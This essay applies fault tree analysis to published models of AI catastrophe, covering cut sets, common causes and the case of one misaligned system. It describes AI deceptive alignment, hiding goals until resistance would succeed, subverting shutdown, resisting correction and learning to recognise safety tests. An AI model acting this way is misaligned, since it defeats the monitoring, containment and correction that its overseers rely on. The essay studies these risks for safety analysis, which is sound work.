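# Is a Single Event Enough for AI Catastrophe?

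## What does it mean for one event to be enough?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much would have to go wrong before a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some think a single misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could end human control, while others think many separate safeguards would have to fail first.

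The two camps tend to build their models differently. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short text on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one writer as an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models disaster from power-seeking AI as requiring all of six conditions, so its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models it as following from any one of several conditions, so its probability cannot be lower than that of the most likely condition. Both models simplify, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

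Engineers have had a notation for such mixtures since the early 1960s. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace it to Watson, a Bell Telephone Labs engineer who worked on the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The nuclear, aerospace and car industries now use the notation routinely.

### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the events that could cause it. The outcome is called the top event and appears at the top of the diagram. From there the analyst works downwards in small steps. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of a tap from which no water flows. The analyst starts with the immediate causes, that the tap has failed or that no water is reaching it, before considering something more remote, such as a burst main in the street. The analysis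 ends at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave the rest insufficient to cause the top event. The number of events in a minimal cut set is its order. NASA treats a minimal cut set of order one as a weak link that should be a target for upgrades and prevention. The single event can be a human error as well as a broken part.

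Here is a small tree for AI catastrophe. Let A be the event that alignment training fails to give a system the goals its developers intended. Let C be the event that containment breaks and the system gets out of its computing environment, and M the event that monitoring misses what it is doing. S stands for some event that would be enough without any of these. The best-known candidate for S is one system's gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. The tree is then:

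Top event = S OR (A AND C AND M)

Each of the four basic events either happens or does not, which makes sixteen combinations. Nine of them are cut sets: the eight that include S, and {A, C, M}. Most of the nine contain unnecessary events. For instance, {S, A} leads to catastrophe, but S is enough without A. Removing the unnecessary events leaves two minimal cut sets, {S} of order one and {A, C, M} of order three. Pessimists claim that the true tree of AI catastrophe contains minimal cut sets like {S}, while optimists claim that it contains only ones like {A, C, M}.

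The same tree also shows how to prevent catastrophe. A path set is a set of basic events such that, if none of them happens, the top event cannot happen. To prevent catastrophe in the small tree, S and at least one of A, C and M must not happen, so the minimal path sets are {S, A}, {S, C} and {S, M}. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, describes a mechanical way to find them, which is to swap every AND for an OR and every OR for an AND, replace each failure by its absence, and find the minimal cut sets of the new tree. Here the swap gives S AND (A OR C OR M), whose minimal cut sets are the same three pairs.

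S appears in every minimal path set, because an event that is enough by itself has to be stopped whatever else anyone does. A developer can choose which of A, C and M to stop, and one who could make containment perfect would not need the monitoring. Larger trees leave more choice. Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022), in *BFL*, work through a fragment of a tree for COVID-19 on building sites. In it, the virus is present if an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects it, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. Keeping the virus out requires blocking one of the two events in each route, which gives four minimal path sets.

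### Two rules of calculation

If the failures in a cut set are independent, so that one occurring does not change the probability of the others, the probability that they all occur is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 0.2, C of 0.1 and M of 0.3. Then {A, C, M} has a probability of 0.006.

The top event's probability is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. If S has a probability of 0.01, the sum is 0.016. The exact figure is 0.01594, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both routes are complete. This overlap hardly matters when probabilities are small, and engineers call the shortcut the rare-event approximation. It always overestimates. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. The sum is 1, which would mean certain failure, but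 the true value is 0.65. The error matters for AI because some people's estimates are not small. If S has a probability of 0.5 and A, C and M each have a probability of 0.9, the sum is 1.229, but a probability can't exceed 1. The exact answer is about 0.86.

An engineering example illustrates both rules. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) computes the probability that the seal on a container fails. One route needs two events, each with a probability of 0.001, so its probability is one in a million. The other needs four failures and has a probability of about three in a trillion, so the total is still about one in a million. However, the order of a set does not determine its probability, because its members may be likely or unlikely and may not be independent.

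Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list it among the method's main limitations, and NASA gives the standard example of a cut set made up of several identical valves, which looks redundant even though one manufacturing defect could jam them all. Analysts can account for this by adding the shared cause to the tree as a separate basic event. Suppose one software flaw, D, would disable both containment and monitoring. The long branch of the small tree becomes A AND (C OR D) AND (M OR D), which contains a new minimal cut set, {A, D}, so two failures are now enough instead of three. If D could also spoil the alignment training, {D} would be a minimal cut set by itself. An analyst who overlooks a common cause can therefore get the order wrong as well as the probability.

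### Conditions and failures

Some members of a cut set are conditions rather than failures. Ruijters and Stoelinga use a fault tree for a computer with a single bus, the channel through which its parts communicate. The designers count a breakdown only while somebody is using the computer, so "in use" belongs to every cut set. The set for the bus is {in use, bus fails}, which has order two. On any working day the computer is already in use, so the bus failure alone is enough to cause a breakdown.

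In a fault tree, an INHIBIT gate lets a failure through only when an enabling condition is present, so it works exactly like an AND gate with two inputs. Andrews and Lunt describe a house event as one the analyst knows to be true or false, and setting it switches whole branches of the tree on or off.

For AI, the obvious condition is that powerful AI is feasible at all, which we can call F. No safeguard is meant to make F false, and if F is false, nothing else in the tree matters. Adding F changes the minimal cut sets to {F, S} and {F, A, C, M}, of orders two and four. By that count, no single event is enough, although the danger has not changed. The useful number is the order given present conditions, which counts only the failures still needed after the conditions already met are removed from the cut set. If F holds, the orders are one and three again.

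A failure that has already happened and cannot be reversed also drops out of the count. NASA gives the example of two redundant pumps. Losing one is marginal while the other runs, but if the analyst assumes that one has already failed, losing the second is critical. Nicoletti and colleagues built a formal logic for such what-if questions. It includes an operation called setting evidence, which fixes an event as failed or working before the analyst looks for the minimal cut sets. If A is fixed as failed in the small tree, the tree reduces to S OR (C AND M). The long route drops from order three to order two, although the design of the safeguards has not changed.

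So the order depends on the date as well as the system, and anybody who states an order should say what they take as given. This may explain part of the dispute over AI. A person who thinks current methods will certainly produce misaligned systems already takes A as given, and will count fewer remaining steps than a person who thinks alignment training will probably work, even if both draw the same tree.

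Conditions and failures can be hard to tell apart. A company's decision to release a powerful model looks like a condition if the company routinely releases models. If a safety review was supposed to stop that release, the decision also marks the failure of a barrier, which is any safeguard that can stop a route to catastrophe. Luck does not count as a barrier, because Andrews and Lunt tell analysts to "assume no miracles" and leave out any unrelated breakdown that would happen to interrupt the accident. By that standard, a chance power cut that halts a runaway system does not raise the order of the route.

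### Which events may count as basic

The number of events needed for a catastrophe depends on what the analyst accepts as a basic event. A fault tree whose only basic event is "AI takes over" has one minimal cut set, of order one, so a single event is enough by definition. "A misaligned system escapes and nobody can stop it" has the same defect less obviously, because "nobody can stop it" covers the failure of monitoring, human intervention and every other safeguard. Described this way, any catastrophe is first-order, even one that required twenty separate mistakes.

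The count should therefore include only basic events that can be described without already saying that other barriers failed. "The system copies itself to a server outside its developer's control" meets this rule, because it describes a failure of containment but leaves open whether anyone notices or can still shut the copy down. "The system becomes unstoppable" does not, because it already implies that the other barriers failed. The rule also applies to S, so the failure of the other barriers must follow from S rather than be part of its description. This rule is hard to apply to a decisive strategic advantage.

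Two parts of NASA's guidance are close to this rule. The inputs to an OR gate may restate the event above them, but in more specific terms, so "valve is closed" becomes "closed by hardware failure", "closed by human error" or "closed for testing". "AI takes over" is no more specific than the top event. The handbook also tells analysts to break an event down further when they cannot show that it is independent of the others in the tree, for example because two systems share a power source. An event whose description includes the failure of monitoring cannot be independent of that failure.

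The rule does not prevent the opposite abuse, splitting one event into many. An optimist could replace "containment breaks" with "the sandbox has a flaw", "the system finds the flaw" and "the system uses it", and so raise the order of {A, C, M} from three to five without adding any safeguards. Some splitting is legitimate, since a system might fail to find a flaw. But the orders of two trees are comparable only if both trees have about the same level of detail, and no formula sets that level. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues note that experts usually build fault trees by hand and check them by judgement, which leaves room for subjectivity and error. Engineers who study pumps can at least consult records of pump failures, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

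### Cut sets and the causes of an accident

A minimal cut set describes one way a system could fail, but accident investigators want to know why it did fail, and the answer need not take the form of a minimal cut set. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out how minimal cut sets relate to the causes of actual failures, using a theory of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

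The simplest test of whether an event caused an accident is whether the accident would have happened without it. This test fails when there is more than one complete route to the accident. If S, A, C and M have all happened, catastrophe would have followed without S, and likewise without A, so by this test neither was a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition avoids this problem by letting the analyst hypothetically disable the competing route before asking whether the event made a difference. An updated version is stricter about which hypothetical changes the analyst may make. A modified version lets the analyst hold other events fixed only at the values they actually had, and it allows a combination of events to count as a single cause.

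In the small tree above, no event feeds two gates. For trees like this, Caltais and colleagues prove that, under both the original and updated definitions, a basic event is a cause of the accident exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose members all happened. Their results give the following for the small tree.

| What happened | Minimal cut sets completed | Causes, original and updated definitions | Causes, modified definition |
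|---|---|---|---|
| S, A and C | {S} | S | S |
| A, C and M | {A, C, M} | A, C and M, each separately | A, C and M, each separately |
| S, A, C and M | {S} and {A, C, M} | S, A, C and M, each separately | the pairs S with A, S with C, and S with M |

In the case where S, A and C happened, alignment training and containment both failed, but neither failure caused the catastrophe, because monitoring held and their route was never complete. The case of A, C and M is the easiest to misread. Each of the three events is a cause, so an investigator can correctly report that the containment break caused the disaster. But this doesn't mean a containment break is enough, because the same break would not have led to catastrophe if monitoring had worked. Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event, and Caltais and colleagues prove that this also holds for the updated definition in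 fault trees. An accident report that lists one cause is therefore consistent with a route of any order. The pairs in the last row, where everything failed, are the minimal path sets from earlier, which are the smallest sets of repairs that would have averted the catastrophe.

Causes are also more sensitive than cut sets to how the analyst draws the tree. Andrews and Lunt observe that different engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system, but that the minimal cut sets will be the same if the logic is the same. The causes can still differ. Caltais and colleagues give the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring when fish are waiting at a lock. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. Suppose the power is off and nobody rings, but the operator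 is at his post. In the plain version of the tree, the public's failure to ring is not a cause of the lock staying shut. In a second version with the same minimal cut sets, it is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one. The researchers regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because the intermediate events in a tree represent real subsystems, which can fail for reasons the analyst never thought of.

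## How many failures do the published fault trees of AI catastrophe require?

At least three published models of AI catastrophe are fault trees or convert easily into one. As drawn, the oldest requires at least six failures for a catastrophe, and the two newer ones each require at least three. However, in all three models the number falls to one under assumptions that some researchers already accept.

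### Six conditions joined by AND

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, present a fault tree called ASI-PATH. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers one scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version produces a more intelligent one, a process known as takeoff, until the result is an ASI that gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction. Six conditions must all hold:

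1. Takeoff can produce a superintelligence.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Only AND gates join these conditions, so all six must occur for the catastrophe to happen, and they form a single minimal cut set of order six. Barrett and Baum explain in a plain-language summary that three of the conditions concern how the AI gains control of the world, and the other three concern how it comes to use that control for catastrophe.

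The possibility of superintelligence and the creation of a seed AI are conditions rather than failures. Developers would create a seed AI on purpose, although Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could stop risky projects. If both conditions hold, catastrophe still requires four failures.

Two of those four depend on the AI itself. Some researchers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make its own goals safe, because intelligent minds tend to become cooperative. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues instead that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, and that an AI built only to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. Deterrence would mean convincing the ASI that an unsafe action is against its own interest. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an ASI that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who accepts both arguments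 is left with two failures: containment fails, and humans fail to make the AI's goals safe.

In a fast takeoff, failed containment might not count as a separate failure either. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one so rapid that people have no opportunity to intervene. If such a takeoff defeats containment, unsafe goals are enough for catastrophe.

| Taken as given | Failures still needed | Order |
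|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All six conditions | 6 |
| Superintelligence is possible and a seed AI exists | Containment, human attempts at safe goals, the AI's own correction of its goals, deterrence | 4 |
| Also, the AI neither corrects its goals nor responds to deterrence | Containment, human attempts at safe goals | 2 |
| Also, a fast takeoff defeats containment | Human attempts at safe goals | 1 |

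The last step is the most doubtful, because a box that cuts the AI off from the outside world does not rely on anyone reacting in time and might hold even in a hard takeoff. Anyone unsure how fast takeoff will be should also keep "takeoff is fast" in the set as a separate event, which leaves the order at two.

The count also depends on what catastrophe means. Barrett and Baum assume that an ASI with a decisive strategic advantage is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this position contestable and do not endorse it. If the permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe, the top event happens as soon as the AI dominates the world, whatever its goals, unless it later hands control back. The tree then no longer needs the conditions about goals and deterrence. If a seed AI already exists, a failure of containment would be enough.

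### Numbers for the six conditions

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns probabilities to the tree, using a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For convenience, it sets the probability of three conditions to 1: that superintelligence is possible, that a seed AI exists and that deterrence fails. This leaves a set of three conditions that must all be met, and Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about each of them.

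Bostrom warns that containment could fail because a weak AI could hide its real goals until it was strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks an AI would reveal its real goals before it learned to deceive people, leaving them time to contain it. Bostrom also thinks human attempts to give an AI safe goals could fail because human values are very hard to build in, while Goertzel thinks these values are only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. They also disagree about whether an AI would correct its own goals. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, because its future self will then be more likely to achieve them, while Goertzel thinks nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values.

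| Failure | Value for Bostrom's view | Value for Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.1 |

Baum and colleagues weight the two views by their own judgement of the arguments and get about 0.25. They chose the values with little effort and mainly for illustration, and they think 0.25 is probably too high because people may never create a seed AI.

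The values show how much it matters to take a condition as given. If we accept that the AI will not correct its own goals, the order falls from three to two for both men. On the values for Bostrom's view, the probability rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, because that condition was already nearly certain. On the values for Goertzel's view, it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

Multiplying the values also assumes that each one already takes account of the others. Baum and colleagues describe how strengthening one of the last two barriers could weaken the other. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but an AI may learn human values partly through contact with people, so confinement could also make unsafe goals more likely. Bostrom has proposed isolating even the scientists on the project, while Goertzel argues that an open project would be safer.

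### Gates of unknown type

Barrett and Baum break some of the six conditions down further, but the type of gate at this lower level is sometimes unclear. For example, containment consists of limits on takeoff, which stop the AI from improving itself, and superintelligence containment, which restricts an ASI once it exists. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either part fails, which describes an OR gate. They then restate this as the AI taking off and the resulting ASI escaping control, which describes an AND gate.

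The AND gate fits their definitions better. If the limits on takeoff work, there is no ASI to contain, and if superintelligence containment works, the ASI never gains a decisive strategic advantage. The model has six kinds of takeoff, since a takeoff may be hard or soft and may come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment can fail because the developers never built any or because the ASI escapes. With an OR gate, any one of these eight events is enough for containment to fail, while an AND gate requires one event of each type, which gives twelve cut sets of order two. Even with an AND gate, a takeoff is enough if the developers have built no superintelligence containment.

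Barrett and Baum offer two alternative breakdowns of human attempts to make an AI's goals safe. One divides the attempts by research approach. The first branch covers mathematically proving, before launch, that the AI's safety measures are correct. The second covers training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff with rewards and punishments. The third covers any other approach. Success with any one approach would make the goals safe, so the gate that joins the branches should be an AND gate.

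Each of the three approaches can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these can happen before or during takeoff, so there are ten events per approach and, with an AND gate, 1,000 minimal cut sets of order three. This gives triple redundancy only if all three approaches are attempted. Because "nobody attempts it" counts as a failure, a project that relies entirely on proofs starts with two of the three failures, and one mistake in its theory would be the third.

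The other breakdown lists the safety measures themselves. Developers can build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, goals that survive self-improvement, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else that might help. They can also take measures during takeoff. Two gates join these events, and Barrett and Baum label both "AND/OR?" because they do not know which type is correct.

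The upper gate combines the failure of the built-in measures with the failure of those used during takeoff. If it is an AND gate, either group of measures could make the goals safe alone. If it is an OR gate, both groups have to work, for example because training during takeoff succeeds only if the AI was built to accept it.

The lower gate joins the failures of the four built-in measures. With an AND gate, any one measure is enough, so an AI that is open to training might not need safe goals at launch because its trainers could correct its goals later. With an OR gate, all four measures must work, because safe goals are useless if they change during takeoff.

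The four combinations have very different cut sets. The last column of the table assumes a hard takeoff, which leaves no time for measures during takeoff.

| Upper gate | Lower gate | Minimal cut sets for unsafe goals | Order | Order in a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One set, containing all five failures | 5 | 4 |
| AND | OR | Four sets, each pairing one built-in measure with the measures during takeoff | 2 | 1 |
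| OR | AND | One set with all four built-in measures, and one with only the measures during takeoff | 4 and 1 | 0 |
| OR | OR | Five sets, one for each failure | 1 | 0 |

An order of zero means that nothing else has to go wrong. If safety requires measures during takeoff, and takeoff is too fast to carry them out, the goals will be unsafe however well the developers work beforehand. A hard takeoff is therefore a possible common cause of failure, since it could defeat containment and half of the goal-safety measures at once.

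So two people could agree about every event in ASI-PATH and still disagree about whether unsafe goals require five failures or one. Barrett and Baum suggest that analysts could assign a probability to each combination of gates, and they list which combination of measures safe goals need as a key uncertainty for future research.

### A bowtie with six threats

A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event, called the top event, in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, each with barriers that might stop it, and the consequences are on the right, with barriers that might limit them. A June 2026 preprint, which was not peer reviewed, presents a bowtie model of losing control of AI. Its top event is the loss of human control, before 2070, over an advanced AI that can act strategically by itself.

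A threat leads to loss of control if all of its barriers fail, so each threat and the failures of its barriers form a minimal cut set. Five threats have three barriers each, so their sets have order four. The misuse of an aligned AI as a weapon has two barriers, so its set has order three. The sets have the following probabilities with the model's central values.

| Threat | Probability of the threat | Probabilities that its barriers fail | Probability of the set |
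|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.6, limits on computing power and model size 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.62% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, limits on computing power and model size 0.4 | 1.98% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.70% |
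| Irreversible lock-in of values | 0.12 | Oversight and updates of values 0.55, interpretability and monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.49% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.6, limits on computing power and model size 0.4 | 2.18% |
| Misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.48% |

The sum is about 12.4%. Misuse is the least likely threat but has the second most probable set, because it has one barrier fewer.

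The modellers report a median of 12.8%. They gave each input a range instead of a single value and drew 1,000 random combinations from the ranges. Most of the gap arises because the ranges for four of the threats extend further above the central value than below it. Using the average of each range instead of its central value gives a sum of 12.9%.

They also report that 90% of their results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%, and take this narrow interval as a sign of robustness. But they drew every input independently, so a high value for one barrier tended to cancel a low value for another. If the estimates are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic, these errors don't cancel. The result is about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and about 30% with every input at the top.

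A more serious problem is that the model treats the barriers as independent. Deceptive alignment means that a system appears to have the intended goals while pursuing others. The model's three barriers against it are training to accept correction, interpretability and monitoring, and alignment techniques. A capable deceiver might defeat all three by behaving well whenever it is in training or under observation. If it does, the three failure probabilities are all 1, and deceptive alignment becomes a minimal cut set by itself. The probability of this set rises from 2.7% to 20%, and the model's total rises to about 30%.

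This is an extreme case, but a much weaker dependence also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deceptive system defeats all three barriers, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The probability of the set is then 4.4%, more than 1.5 times the original figure.

Some of the threats also break the rule that a basic event should not already include the failure of other barriers. "Subverted shutdown" is the clearest case, because its barriers include a hardware failsafe and redundant kill switches, which probably would not work if the AI had already subverted the shutdown mechanisms. Removing them leaves a set of order two, the subverted shutdown and the failure of limits on computing power and model size, and raises the probability from 2.2% to 5.6%.

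The inputs have little support. For eleven of the seventeen barrier entries in the table, the modellers acknowledge in their notes that no direct quotation supports the range or rating they used. They inferred the failure rate of sandboxing partly from experiments in which a person played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human guard to release it. The total of about 12% is therefore weak evidence about the real probability, although the tree's structure is still useful for finding cut sets.

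Loss of control in this model need not be permanent, so a catastrophe may require further failures on the right of the diagram. One of the six consequences is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. Emergency shutdown worldwide (failure probability 0.7), emergency isolation of the AI (0.65) and international governance (0.5) could each still prevent it. Including these three barriers raises the order of the sets to seven, or six for misuse, and puts the probability of this consequence at about 2.8%. But some of them resemble barriers that have already failed. International governance, for instance, is also a barrier against power-seeking and misuse, so it may add no protection on those routes.

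### Alignment and corrigibility

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a simpler tree. It starts from transformative AI, defined as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. The first branch is whether the AI takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and humans cannot interfere. If it does, the next branch is whether its goals are compatible with long-run human flourishing. An AI with compatible goals may still be non-corrigible, meaning it cannot or will not correct its goals when circumstances change.

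Doom, in their model, means human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Let p₁ be the probability of transformative AI, p₂ of a takeover if such AI arrives, p₃ of misalignment if there is a takeover, and p₄ of non-corrigibility if the AI is initially aligned. Then:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents the formula from counting the same case twice. It does not add another requirement, because an AI that is misaligned from the start leads to doom anyway. In the notation of fault trees, the model is:

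Doom = transformative AI AND takeover AND (misalignment OR non-corrigibility)

It has two minimal cut sets, both of order three: {transformative AI, takeover, misalignment} and {transformative AI, takeover, non-corrigibility}.

The set with non-corrigibility is the less familiar one. Growiec and Prettner give the example of an aligned AI that causes severe climate change through rapid economic growth. Humans would want to change course once the danger became clear, but the AI would keep pursuing its existing goals. Pollutants whose effects appear only after many years could cause the same conflict.

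Alignment and corrigibility are both necessary in this model, so Growiec and Prettner have in effect chosen an OR gate where Barrett and Baum were undecided. The "openness to training" in ASI-PATH is close to corrigibility, and Barrett and Baum consider the possibility that an AI with this property would not need safe goals at launch. Growiec and Prettner rule this out because they expect a misaligned AI that has taken over to prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it.

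They also give reasons to expect a takeover once transformative AI exists. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to competitors that do not, and an AI with almost any open-ended goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. If a reader accepts these arguments and expects transformative AI to arrive, the number of events required for doom falls from three to one, and either misalignment or non-corrigibility is enough.

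However, "takeover" is a doubtful basic event. If humans can no longer interfere, containment, monitoring and human intervention must already have failed, so the order of three may leave out several failed safeguards. In other cases there may be none to leave out, because Growiec and Prettner also count it as a takeover when people voluntarily hand over decisions to become more efficient. Splitting takeover into these two cases would give one branch with several barriers and another with hardly any.

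Growiec and Prettner fill in the formula with invented values to show which combinations would match well-known estimates of the probability of doom, not to estimate the true probability. The results range from 0.01% to 95%, although the cut sets are the same throughout. Setting all four probabilities to an agnostic 0.5 gives 19%. A much less agnostic set of values, with transformative AI certain, takeover and misalignment at 0.3 each and non-corrigibility at 0.5, gives about 20%. Non-corrigibility contributes slightly more of that 20% than misalignment does, 10.5 percentage points against 9.

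### Failures that nobody has listed

These counts all assume that the trees are complete. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that current methods can produce complete trees for AI. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and mainly covers misuse for cyberattacks, misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some kinds of loss of control. Classical risk assessment, they write, assumes that analysts can broadly identify the ways a system might fail before it does. That assumption holds for a nuclear reactor with well-understood components. Advanced AI systems, however, have general-purpose capabilities and operate in open-ended environments, so they can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

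An overlooked route to catastrophe would add a minimal cut set to the tree, and that set might have only one member. A published tree with no first-order set therefore shows only that the analysts did not find one or did not include it. Analysts can also overlook a barrier, which would make the listed orders too low. But if a missing route has order one, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, however many extra barriers the other routes have.

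Barrett and Baum allow for unknown routes by adding branches such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". These keep the tree formally complete, but each counts as a single event, so the tree doesn't show how many failures those routes would really require.

Participants in the workshop said that many current models effectively give a lower bound on the risk, because they may include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues consider such models useful for comparing safety measures but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Loss of control is especially hard to cover because there are no historical cases to learn from. Risk models are also usually checked by comparing their predictions with past outcomes, which is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

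Jackson and colleagues are equally critical of assuming independence. They say that most current models do this and that it is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, will probably also be good at evading detection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. In some cases the correlation estimates would be so uncertain that there would be no point in including them.

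They prefer to build several models with different structures and compare the results. If the models agree, confidence in the answer increases, and if they disagree, the disagreement helps identify the assumptions that matter most. The main structural disagreement between ASI-PATH and Growiec and Prettner's tree is whether safe goals and openness to correction can substitute for each other or are both necessary. The bowtie's most important assumption is that a system able to defeat one barrier is no more likely to defeat the next.

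## Could one misaligned AI system with a decisive advantage be enough?

The best-known argument that a single failure would be enough concerns an adversary rather than a broken part. A valve that jams does nothing to the other valves, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to defeat every safeguard in its way. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone runs an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it.
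2. The system's goals conflict with human survival.
3. It behaves as its developers want until resistance would fail, because they would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered its goals earlier.
4. It then defeats containment, monitoring and human intervention.

In the set {A, C, M} from the small tree, containment failure and monitoring failure were separate events with their own probabilities. Here, both result from the system's goals and abilities. If the argument is right, an analyst who lists them as further requirements has mistaken the effects of one event for separate causes.

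### Why the system would be dangerous

The system does not need to hate people to kill them. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) imagines choosing at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. As in Omohundro's chess example, more resources make the goal easier to reach, and people consume resources and could threaten the plan by building a rival AI.

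Bensinger thinks current methods will produce systems whose plans are more like these random ones than like the plans of very clever humans. Although developers train their models largely on human writing, he argues that a system can learn to predict humans without becoming like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds.

He also expects an AI with the abilities of a human scientist to become far better than any human almost immediately. It could think faster, be better at mathematics, run on more hardware or improve the hardware it had, and he claims that any one of these advantages would be enough. In a fault tree they would be inputs to an OR gate, so AI would stay near the human level long enough for society to adapt only if all of them were absent or weak. He cites the board game Go, where within a year AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best.

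A system able to take over the world might not do it, as people have sometimes held back. For a few years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how an American plan from that period collapsed when Stalin realised that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and the result was the Cold War rather than American rule. Bostrom argues that many of the factors that restrain humans in this position would not apply to an AI. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept the bet whenever its chance of winning was above 50%.

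It is doubtful that the American nuclear monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army. Having a weapon that nobody else has may therefore fall well short of the decisive advantage the argument requires.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn to make something safe by watching earlier versions fail. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this will not work for AI that is capable enough to kill everyone. He calls the first use of an AI at that level the "first critical try". Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but what they learn has to carry over to a system that they could not safely test. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and he expects that with unlimited retries, people would work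 out within a century which ideas succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage from the book's online resources, reproduced in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides time into Before and After. Developers have to align an AI Before, while it cannot yet kill them or resist being aligned, and the alignment has to last into After, when one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Jakub Kraus reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and, as the title indicates, considers the matter unsettled.

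The argument about the first critical try shows that nobody could correct a failure at that point, but not that failure is likely. In a fault tree, the argument removes the barrier of noticing a mistake and trying again. People who accept the argument can still disagree about whether the first try will succeed. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively in the near future.

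One reason for pessimism is that failed alignment may be hard to see. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Developers can reveal some misaligned behaviour by putting a model in a staged situation where deception would benefit it. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, they may turn an evident failure into a hidden one by teaching the model to recognise the tests or to deceive better.

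### When barrier failures become effects

Let E be the event that someone runs a misaligned system of some stated capability. As before, C means that containment breaks and M that monitoring misses what the system is doing. Let H mean that human intervention fails. If E happens, the probability of a catastrophe by this route is:

P(C given E) × P(M given E and C) × P(H given E, C and M)

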